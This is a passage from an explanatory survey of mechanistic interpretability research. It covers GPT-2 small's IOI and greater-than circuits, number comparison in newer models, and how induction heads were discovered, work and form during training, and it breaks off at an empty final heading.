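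In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to which name came first, and the wording of the template made little difference. Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals that directed its attention differed sharply. When the subject came first, several heads marked the recipient as the second item in a pair. That description did not apply when the recipient came first, and the circuit instead used more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the grouping. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that GPT-2 small encodes which member of the pair was repeated. It also means a single IOI circuit, averaged over both orders, combines two somewhat different ways of finding the name.

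This dependence on name order doesn't hold for every model. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped mainly by wording. Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, mGPT. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to a language, which a count of shared heads would have missed.

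### How the knockout method changes the result

Circuits can outscore the model on ordinary prompts too. Zhang and colleagues evaluated several IOI circuits on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. Under mean ablation, two circuits found by automated searches scored 1.17 and 1.49. When the researchers instead replaced the removed parts' outputs with those from individual three-name prompts, the scores fell to 0.89 and 1.00.

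The published 26-head circuit scored 0.96 under mean ablation but only 0.64 with individual replacements. Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%, while the share of the model's errors it reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%. The circuit was the same in both tests, so a single faithfulness score depends as much on the replacement method as on the circuit. Individual replacements also introduce names and objects from another sentence, and some of the additional errors may match the model's by chance, so this method isn't simply better.

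Zhang and colleagues then looked at what the published circuit leaves out when GPT-2 small makes a mistake. They studied the 137 errors that only their extended circuit reproduced. This circuit restores heads that the published one omits. In each prompt, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". The extended circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but kept the S-inhibition heads' output as it was before the replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

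The object being given therefore affects which name the model chooses, partly by changing the S-inhibition signal, although none of the proposed rules includes the object. The researchers don't know which property of the word matters. Mean ablation removes much of this influence because each template's average combines sentences about many different objects. As with the second "Mary", the isolated circuit avoids some of the model's mistakes because the experimenter has removed the information that causes them.

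## How GPT-2 small compares years

When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", information about the 32 must reach the final "17", because the model computes its answer there. Something at that position must then favour larger numbers, since the output probabilities rise sharply just above 32. The outputs don't show whether one part of the model does this or many, or whether the model treats 32 as a quantity or only as a label.

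### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, using contrast prompts whose start year ends in 01. They first patched each component's direct path to the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. They then looked for components that act through those MLPs. MLP 11 depends mainly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

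The circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, all acting at the last position. The heads attend to YY and bring information about it to that position. When the researchers replaced the heads' values with those from the 01 prompt, the circuit stopped working entirely, which fits the idea that the values carry the year. The values depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and on heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt to the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's difference, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. A longer version of the circuit, which starts from the input tokens, scored 71.5%.

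The cutoff at YY was sharper in both the shorter circuit (8%) and the longer one (10.5%) than in the full model (6.0%). Parts of the model outside the circuit may normally blur the cutoff.

In the opposite experiment, the circuit received the 01 prompt and the rest of the model received the original. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all years after 01 would score zero on average, so the patched model must have favoured early years. We would expect this if the circuit still worked but had 01 as its start year. The negative score is better evidence that the circuit controls the answer than a fall to zero would be, since general damage to the model could also reduce the score to zero.

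As with the IOI circuit, the faithfulness score depends on what replaces the removed parts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represented the published year circuit as 235 connections and built rival circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from one connection to 75% of them. For each pair of rivals, they checked which gave valid years more often on new prompts and which had the better faithfulness score.

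When the removed connections carried signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs. When they carried zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Hanna and colleagues used signals from other prompts, which is the more reliable method, although all their replacements came from prompts with years ending in 01.

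Automated searches have also found circuits for this task. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports circuits with faithfulness above 90% in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), however, the manually found circuit performed better than automatically found circuits of the same size. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that searches need far fewer connections for high faithfulness when they distinguish between token positions. This makes sense for the year task, where the early layers operate at YY and the later ones at the last position.

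### Why the heads promote a wrong answer

Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into logits, to examine what each component contributes. They found that the heads promote YY more strongly than any other token in the vocabulary. For a war that began in 1732, the heads push the model towards "32", which the task counts as invalid. This was not visible in the model's outputs because its most likely ending was always a later year.

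The researchers conclude that the heads' output gives the MLPs the year the war began. Induction may explain why that output favours the start year itself, which is a wrong answer. The final "17" appeared earlier, followed by "32", so an induction head should attend to "32" and raise its score. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) classifies four of the seven heads in the year circuit (5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10) as induction heads. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, also help detect the repeated name in IOI.

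If this is right, the heads do what they would do in any repeated sequence, and the MLPs turn the result into a range of later years. Evidence from training fits this account. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed the Pythia models through training and found that the greater-than ability appeared immediately after induction heads, which formed after about two billion tokens in most of the models. The timing alone doesn't prove that one depends on the other. Prompts that supply a different century for the answer, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 18", would help test the account, but Hanna and colleagues report none.

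Head 9.1 may be an exception, because its direct effect on the answer was large. If it only promoted YY, patching would make it promote 01 instead, and the score should hardly change because both answers are invalid. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studied the same head in lists of numbers, number words and months, and concluded that it is a successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence. After 32, it would promote 33, which is a valid answer.

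Faumi and Sumanathilaka call head 9.1 of GPT-2 small a "comparison head". They studied DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 fails at IOI, choosing the right name only 35.2% of the time. But on the greater-than task it gives 75.0% of its probability to valid years, compared with 85.5% for GPT-2 small. Its head 4.1 has almost the same attention pattern as head 9.1, with a mean correlation of 0.945.

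The largest contributions in DistilGPT-2 came from head 4.1 and the MLPs of its last two layers. The matching attention patterns show that the two heads attend to the same tokens, but a head that only copied the start year would have the same pattern. The study doesn't test the full path from start year to answer, so it gives little reason to attribute the comparison to the head rather than the MLPs. It does suggest that the task needs fewer layers than GPT-2 small uses.

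### How the MLPs divide the work

The output profile gave no reason to expect that several MLPs would share the comparison. Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP's direct path to the logits and, separately, only its paths through later MLPs, and measured how far performance fell in each case.

| MLP | Direct path patched | Paths through later MLPs patched | Effect according to the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
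| 8 | 14% | 39% | marks YY, with no preference for later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | raises the years after YY |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | raises the years after YY |
| 11 | not reported | no such paths | raises roughly the first 50 years after YY |

MLP 8 mainly supplies information to the other MLPs, MLP 10 mainly affects the answer directly, and MLP 9 does both to a similar extent. These figures probably overstate what the model would lose if the MLPs contributed nothing, because a patched MLP pushes the model towards years after 01.

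MLP 11 helps explain why the model prefers plausible durations. It also takes part in comparing the years, and the outputs had given no sign that one component did both. But its limit of about 50 years can't fully explain the pattern of the model's probabilities, which fall after only 15 to 20 years.

### Why one neuron cannot make the comparison

MLP 10 contains 3,072 neurons. Each one computes a single number from its input, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Its direct effect on the answer is therefore a product:

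contribution to an ending = activation for this start year × fixed weight for that ending

The start year changes only the neuron's activation. This can make the neuron's pattern stronger or weaker, or reverse it if the activation is negative, but it can't change the pattern's shape. The scores should jump between 25 and 26 for a war that began in 1725, and between 65 and 66 for one that began in 1765. A single neuron can't move the jump from one place to the other.

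Several neurons together can do this. For example, four neurons could have thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80. When the start year is at or above a neuron's threshold, the neuron activates and lowers the score of every ending at or below that threshold by 1. The table shows the sum of their contributions.

| Start year | Ending 10 | Ending 30 | Ending 50 | Ending 70 | Ending 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
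| 1725 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1745 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1765 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, every ending before the start year loses points, and every later ending keeps its score. The cutoff is only approximate. For 1765, the invalid ending 62 loses no points because the nearest active threshold is 60. More neurons with other thresholds would make the cutoff more precise.

Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron in MLP 10 separately and found that most had almost no effect. None of the ten most important neurons computes greater-than alone. The fourth most important raises later years whatever the start year, so it can improve the score without comparing years. The tenth lowers all endings when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few valid endings remain.

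Summed, the ten neurons roughly reproduce the comparison. With the top 100 or 200 neurons, the scores consistently rise between YY and the year after it. The logit lens ignores layer normalisation, so the researchers also measured the neurons' effects by path patching. They found the same patterns, with effects that differed only in size.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) re-examined MLP 10 using a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few of its own features active at a time. For the year task, the important features in MLP 10 received two-digit numbers through head 9.1, which agrees with the original circuit. The three features that varied most between start years each responded to a range of years and raised the model's scores for the years that followed, much like the imaginary neurons above.

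A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that result with neurons took many more of them. This advantage disappeared when the 24th feature was added, because it raised all the years about equally and performance dropped sharply. Removing that feature recovered much of the lost performance. The transcoder never matched the full model. The experiment also set everything else in MLP 10 to zero, which is the kind of replacement that Geng and colleagues found least reliable for this task.

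It is also uncertain whether features like these are part of the model or artifacts of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, all for models newer than GPT-2 small, and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between transcoders trained from different random starts, and contributed little to reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The simple account of year ranges would be more convincing if the same features appeared in several independently trained transcoders.

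### Years in numerical order

A more ambitious explanation is that GPT-2 small represents years as points along a scale and compares them by position. Hanna and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this. They took one prompt for each of the 97 start years and plotted the model's vectors for these prompts in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

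The years lie in numerical order along a curve in the input to MLP 8 and in the output of head 7.10, which is part of the circuit. They don't in the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit. The model's initial embeddings of the numbers are already in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate group. The heads would only have to join this group to the rest and move the result to the last position.

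The idea that GPT-2 small compares years using orderly representations of them was attractive because, in earlier research, a small network trained on modular addition developed orderly number representations only when it stopped memorising and began to generalise. But an orderly arrangement alone doesn't show that the model uses it. Nearby years tend to occur in similar texts, so training could arrange them in order for reasons unrelated to comparison.

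The researchers therefore tried to remove the structure, first by deleting the directions they had plotted, which changed performance little. They then used LEACE, which erases whatever a linear readout could recover about a chosen variable, to remove YY from the heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the model kept about four fifths of its score.

The 17-point loss is larger than the 9 points lost when only the circuit received the original prompt, so the ordered structure may well contribute something. But most of the ability doesn't depend on the part of that structure that these tests removed.

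The tests don't show what the MLPs use instead. An MLP can respond to non-linear combinations of its inputs, which linear erasure doesn't remove. These combinations could still encode the size of the number, or they could only distinguish one year from another, which is all a lookup table needs. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out a numerical scale.

### Other prompts that need a number

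Hanna and colleagues tried the year circuit on related prompts. In the table, 32 stands in for the various numbers they used, and the last column gives the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered on its own.

| Prompt | Suitable answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Recovered by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | larger | larger | 98.8% |
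| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | larger | larger | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | larger | larger | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | larger | 32 | uses other parts |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16 | smaller | smaller or larger | uses other parts |
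| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | often 04 | uses other parts |

The first two results show that the circuit isn't specific to one sentence, or even to dates. The increasing list needs additional components. Adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%. Such partial transfer is common. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt variants, none of them from the year task, and found only 43 pairs in which each variant's circuit worked on the other. Hanna and colleagues tested only whether the circuit from the year prompts worked on the other prompts, not the reverse.

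In the fourth and fifth prompts, the circuit works, but GPT-2 small shouldn't be using it. The model answers as if the war had ended after 1732, although the sentence needs the year the war started. Patching parts of the circuit improves performance on these prompts because it weakens the model's tendency to predict larger numbers.

When prompted with "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 small always repeats the number it was given, as simple induction would. The year circuit could solve the problem, but the model relies on a different set of heads and MLPs.

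Hanna and colleagues also tested lists of random numbers from one century, such as "1743, 1712, 1768, 17", where no answer is wrong. After short lists, GPT-2 small mostly gave a number larger than the last one, using the year circuit. As the lists grew longer, the share of smaller numbers rose smoothly, reaching 50% for lists of 20. A model with no preference would also average about 50%, so the model's default preference for larger numbers seems to fade as the prompt gives more evidence that the list has no order.

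Successor heads are one possible source of this default. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that such a head in Pythia-1.4B promotes the next number and also has a general bias against numbers smaller than its input. If head 9.1 has the same bias, it would favour larger numbers wherever it attends to a number. The bias might also explain why GPT-2 small continues "1701, 1703, 17" with 04, although that answer comes from parts outside the year circuit.

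### What the prompts alone could have shown

Several of these prompts could have exposed a flawed rule without anyone looking inside the model. An experimenter might have concluded from the original sentences that GPT-2 small works out which years make sense. The prompts about prices and about when a war ended would seem to confirm this, but the "ended ... started" and BC prompts would refute it, because the model's answers to them make no sense.

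The first five prompts in the table fit a simpler rule, that the model always gives a number larger than the last one, but "1732 is smaller than 17" and the decreasing list refute it. The random lists also show that the preference for larger numbers depends on what came before. One could therefore have learned from outputs alone that GPT-2 small favours larger numbers in some contexts and recognises those contexts badly.

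Internal tests showed that GPT-2 small answers the reversed dates wrongly using the same circuit that gives right answers elsewhere, but fails on the "smaller than" prompt because it doesn't use that circuit. The outputs alone could not have shown which errors share a cause.

### Lookup or numerical knowledge

Hanna and colleagues place the circuit somewhere between numerical knowledge and a lookup table. They cite the failed test of the ordered years and the model's inability to handle "less than" or "equal to" as evidence against general numerical knowledge. They also argue against simple memorisation, because the model identifies the relevant number and activates the same mechanism in several contexts.

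Failing at "less than" doesn't show that a model has no representation of quantity, because it could represent the sizes of numbers well and still fail to produce a smaller one when the sentence requires it. The results on reversed dates suggest this kind of error, since the circuit produces later years where earlier ones are needed. But they don't show that the model represents quantity either, because a memorised table of later years would produce the same error.

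The neurons provide better evidence about how the circuit works. A table with a separate row for every start year should contain parts that matter for only one year, and a digit-by-digit comparison should contain parts that respond to the tens or the units. The neurons and features described so far mostly respond to broad ranges of years, and their sum produces the cutoff. This doesn't fit either program well and is closer to a set of overlapping rules of the form "if the war began around here, favour these years", which training could produce with or without a general concept of size.

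One way to test how the MLPs use the start-year signal would be to give them a mixture of the signals for two years, such as 1720 and 1760. If they treat the signal as a quantity, the cutoff should move to near 40. If they only detect individual years, the result should look more like two separate answers added together. Hanna and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Number comparison in newer models

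There is clearer evidence of a real comparison in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* studies this model on prompts that ask for the maximum of two numbers, and describes the following steps.

1. The model encodes the size of the first number along a single direction at that number's position.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the second number's position, where it is added to the vector that already encodes the second number along another direction.
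3. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges.
4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these local results into a signal for which of the two numbers is larger.

The last step records the position of the larger number, much as GPT-2 small's signal for the repeated name records a position. Copying internal activity from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3. The copied activity indicated that the first number was larger, but did not include the number 60.

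Qwen's circuit broadly resembles the year circuit in GPT-2 small. In both, a head carries one number forward and MLP neurons each cover part of the range. But in Qwen, the researchers could change the answer predictably by moving the vectors along the directions that encode size, which is the causal evidence Hanna and colleagues had looked for in GPT-2 small.

The two results are compatible because the tests were different. The Qwen study shows that changing the encoded size is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs those directions. Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small could still do the task after the ordering of years was erased from its representations. Qwen might also still do its task after such an erasure, and GPT-2 small's answers might change under the kind of substitution that worked in Qwen.

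Other recent work suggests that newer models don't always use what they represent. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a simple linear classifier could identify the larger of two numbers from a model's internal vectors, even when the numbers were close together. When the numbers were in different notations, the models' own answers were much worse. So in newer models, as in GPT-2 small, an orderly representation of numbers is weak evidence that the model's answers depend on it.

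Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They compared two explanations of how the models answer. In the first, a model converts both lengths to a common scale, so its preference should depend on the true difference between them. In the second, which is simpler, the model separately weighs which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. These two cues favour different answers in this example, because 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit.

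When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the true difference explained 69% of the variation in the model's preferences, and the two simple cues explained 82%. When one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true difference explained only 2%, and the cues explained 76%. Changing the internal directions that matched the cues also shifted the answers more effectively than changing those that matched the alternatives. A model about thirty times the size of GPT-2 small can therefore get most comparisons right by combining partial cues, and its mistakes occur mainly where those cues conflict.

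## How models continue a repeated sequence

Studies of the IOI and greater-than tasks began with something GPT-2 small could do and then looked for the cause inside the model. Elhage and colleagues describe the discovery of induction heads in the opposite order. They found an unexplained connection in a model's weights, guessed its purpose from how the heads behaved on a page of text, and then tested the guess on repeated sequences. Their paper credits Chris Olah with the discovery but doesn't describe how he made it, so the actual order may have been less tidy.

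### From the weights to a hypothesis

The model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head to form its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Queries and keys affect where the head attends, and values affect what it copies.

Elhage and colleagues used the weights to measure how strong each connection between heads could be, without running the model on text. They multiplied the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream by the matrix through which a later head reads from it. The product is close to zero if the later head does not read from the part of the stream that the earlier one writes to. Most pairs of heads had no noticeable connection. The exception was a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and whose output fed the keys of several second-layer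 heads.

To find out what this connection did, the researchers displayed the heads' attention on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats names such as "Dursley" and "Potters". The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next, which suggested that they perform induction. The researchers warned that one well-known paragraph was weak evidence of how the heads behave in general.

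### Why random tokens are the harder test

Names are weak evidence for induction because simpler mechanisms can also complete them. One-layer models can't form induction heads, but most of their heads still copy. They attend to earlier tokens that, based on the training text, could plausibly follow the current one, and raise those tokens' scores. Some heads partly specialise in names that the tokenizer splits when no space comes before them. After the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph". It relies on a learned association between "R" and "alph", whereas an induction head would rely on what followed "R" earlier in the text.

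Elhage and colleagues therefore gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Random tokens have no usual neighbours, so knowing which words go together doesn't help. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that didn't use the earlier repetitions would guess the next token correctly about once in 50,000 attempts. The induction rule works as well here as on names, and the heads attended where the rule predicted. Such sequences are very unlike the training text, so the heads probably don't depend on a stored list of familiar phrases.

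A head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back would also pass the random test if every repetition has the same length. The Harry Potter paragraph makes that explanation unlikely because the distances between repeated names vary, so the two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone.

An experimenter could run the random-sequence test without looking inside the model, by checking whether its predictions improve on the second repetition. An improvement would show that the model can repeat arbitrary sequences, but not that this ability depends on two heads in different layers.

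### How the two heads work together

Suppose the text so far is "lamp fish red lamp". The model should predict "fish", which followed "lamp" the first time.

1. At each position, the previous-token head in the first layer attends one token back and writes a record of that token. The position of "fish" now also contains a record of "lamp".
2. At the final "lamp", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token.
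3. The induction head forms its keys from the records in step 1, so the query for "lamp" matches the key at "fish".
4. The head attends to "fish" and copies it, which raises its logit.

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Match with current token "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | no |
| 2 | fish | lamp | yes |
| 3 | red | fish | no |
| 4 | lamp | red | no |

This is K-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's keys. The word "fish" affects only what the second head copies. Any other word after "lamp" would receive the same attention. If nothing matches, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

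This mechanism needs more than one ordinary attention layer. In a one-layer model, the attention from "lamp" to "fish" can depend only on those two tokens and their positions, since no earlier head has recorded what came before "fish". The previous-token head's attention pattern doesn't show what the head is for, and Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who ignored K-composition would completely misunderstand its role.

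In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how much of the heads' contribution to performance this account explains. In similar two-layer models, Redwood replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing that head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained.

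### Checking the mechanism against the weights

If this account is right, the weights should have two properties. When the induction head attends to a token, it should raise that token's score, and a query for a token should match a record of the same token. Each is a property of a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such a matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain combinations of tokens without otherwise changing them.

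With a vocabulary of two tokens, if attending to either token raises its own score by 2 and the other's by 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. If the two increases are swapped, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the second is negative because the head favours the token it isn't attending to. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, whereas a matrix that copies or matches tokens should have mostly positive ones.

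All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. This is good evidence but not proof, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own score. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score by 1.

The researchers also considered whether their check was circular, because they had selected these heads for their strong K-composition and then used the K-composition matrix as evidence about them. They answer that a strong connection gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. Reversing every sign in the matrix would leave the connection equally strong but make the head avoid matches. They add that the selection did not favour heads that copy.

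The evidence is convincing for the matching matrix but weaker than it looks for copying, because 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model also seemed to copy. If copying is that common in the two-layer model, we would expect most heads to pass the copying test, whatever the reason for choosing them.

Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code for the diagram that had singled out these heads. The code had measured how far an induction head's queries use the same part of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to, which is close to the mechanism itself. It therefore responded strongly to induction and hid other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The answer about circularity still holds, since the faulty measure also ignored signs.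 But the model was more complicated than first described, which fits Redwood's finding that some of the attention depends on longer matches.

### How training produces the mechanism

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later found the same mechanism in a model whose weights are much easier to read. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they trained a model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input listed item–label pairs, then repeated one item, and the model had to give that item's label.

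The researchers rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions, so that one entry might be how strongly position 7 attends to position 6. Each part of the model has one dominant pattern. The first head attends to the previous position, the second matches the repeated item against what the first retrieved, and the output layer gives the token that the second head retrieves. Because the rewritten weights cover every possible input, they describe the model's behaviour completely, apart from some noise left over from training.

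To explain how training arrives at this structure, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further. They proved that, under their assumptions, training can change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. By the end of training, only three of these changes had grown large, and they corresponded to the three steps of induction. When they restricted training to those three, the model learned slightly faster.

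The three steps develop in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them:

- The output step develops first. Before the heads have learned where to attend, they average over the whole context. The average includes the right label, so passing it on improves the answer slightly.
- Matching develops next. The untrained first head also averages over earlier tokens, which gives each label a faint record of its own item for the second head to match.
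- Attention to the previous token develops last, when the other two steps can already use a clearer record.

With N pairs in the context, the first step forms in time proportional to N and the complete mechanism in time proportional to N². Doubling a long list should therefore roughly quadruple the time the induction head takes to form. The timing proof relies on strong assumptions: all weights start at zero, only the three important quantities can change, and the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The proof explains why longer contexts could delay induction, but it doesn't predict how long GPT-2 small would take to learn it.

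### A second route in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 can also perform induction using token positions. In the "lamp fish red lamp" example, an earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to that position and attends to position 2, which holds "fish". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its keys.

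The position route is possible in GPT-2 because its heads can copy position codes from the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use position codes only to compute attention, so their heads can't copy them. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both versions, suggests that the position route forms less easily because the model has to do arithmetic on positions. A model without copyable position codes might in theory reconstruct the positions, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that this happens.

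GPT-2 small has duplicate token heads, which could serve the position route, and previous-token heads, which could serve K-composition. In the IOI task, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 rely on previous-token heads. This is evidence that they use K-composition, but it doesn't rule out that they also make some use of positions.

The K-composition and position routes attend to the same token and copy the same answer, so repeated sequences alone can't distinguish them if both work perfectly. Removing a previous-token head could distinguish them, because it should disrupt K-composition but leave the position route intact, unless that route also uses the head in some other way.

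### Defining induction heads by what they do

Olsson and colleagues wanted to identify induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, where MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse. They therefore defined an induction head by two properties that it must show on repeated random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
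- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the tokens induction would select, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Its copying score, measured on 25 random tokens, is based on the share of the head's total increase in logits that goes to the attended token. This share is rescaled to run from −1, where the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the logit of the attended token.

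This definition lets researchers search for induction heads without first explaining how they work, and it covers both K-composition and the position route. In another comment published with the study, Tom Lieberum reported using it to find likely induction heads in public models, including head 21.20 of GPT-2 XL. In small attention-only models, where both can be measured, scores based on this definition agreed well with scores computed from the weights.

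An induction head is defined by its own behaviour, not by that of the whole model. Measuring the scores requires access to the head's attention and output, and the model's answers alone wouldn't reveal which head met the definition. Even with this access, a high score doesn't show which earlier heads supply the information, or whether the model would fail without this head.

A head's role on random tokens may also differ from its role elsewhere. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet the definition of an induction head, but act as pointers in IOI sentences. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model also meets the definition, with scores of 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On ordinary text, it helped to translate.

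The scores also form a continuum, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Some heads in the larger models score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. They attend to the token an induction head would attend to but don't raise that token's logit. The definition excludes them, although they may well share much of the mechanism that directs an induction head's attention.

### Experiments on repeated text

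People noticed that language models are good at repetition before they knew about the circuit behind it. One reader of *Induction heads—illustrated* commented that the diagram finally explained why GPT is "so strangely good at repetition". Most published behavioural work before 2021, however, studied how much earlier text helps a model predict ordinary passages.

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) summarises several studies of how language models use context. In 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of network, used about 200 tokens of context but used the order of only the last 50. A 2020 study found that changing the context more than 50 tokens back didn't noticeably affect a transformer's average performance. Exact repetitions are probably too rare in ordinary text to affect an average much, so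 these results may not mean that models retain little exact information about distant words.

Armeni and colleagues tested repetition directly in October 2022, ten months after Elhage and colleagues published the mechanism. In their stories, Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. They measured how surprising the second list was to the model, compared with the first. For a noun with probability p:

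surprisal = −log₂ p

repeat surprisal = mean surprisal in the second list ÷ mean surprisal in the first × 100%

Both means leave out the first noun of the list. A noun with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a noun that the model predicts with certainty has none. The table shows the median results for lists of ten unrelated nouns. The second model has GPT-2 small's architecture, but the researchers trained it on much less text.

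| Second list | GPT-2 small | Same architecture, less training text |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns in the same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns in a new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

GPT-2 small therefore uses the order of the nouns as well as their identity. Its performance hardly changed as the text between the lists grew from 26 to 435 tokens. The LSTM did much worse. It recalled mainly the start of the list, and only when the intervening text was short. The transformer architecture makes exact recall possible, but the weaker result in the last column suggests that the model also needs enough training to do it well.

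The simplest induction rule can't fully explain this result. In the list "county, muscle, vapor", a comma comes before both "muscle" and "vapor", so a head that matched only the current comma would not favor "muscle" after "county". Recovering the order requires information from at least one token further back, as in the longer matches that Redwood found in smaller models.

Armeni and colleagues also scrambled the query and key weights in all of GPT-2's attention layers. For lists of ten related nouns, repeat surprisal rose from 3% to 90%, and was the same whether or not the second list kept the original order. Attention is therefore necessary for recalling the order. But the scrambling affected all 144 heads, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matter.

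In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) compared GPT-2's predictions with people's. The two agreed closely when a passage first appeared but soon diverged when it repeated. The researchers traced the difference to specific attention heads in a middle layer. When they made these heads favour recent tokens, with the preference falling as a power of a token's distance, the model's performance became much more like people's.

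We would expect this difference if the heads perform induction, because an exact match far back in the text can be as useful to an induction head as a recent one. Comparing the model's behaviour with people's helped to locate the heads, but people's answers alone couldn't have shown that changing a few heads would make the model's answers more like theirs. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) likewise argues that near-perfect memory for earlier words is one reason newer models are poor guides to human prediction.

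### Copying tokens and copying words

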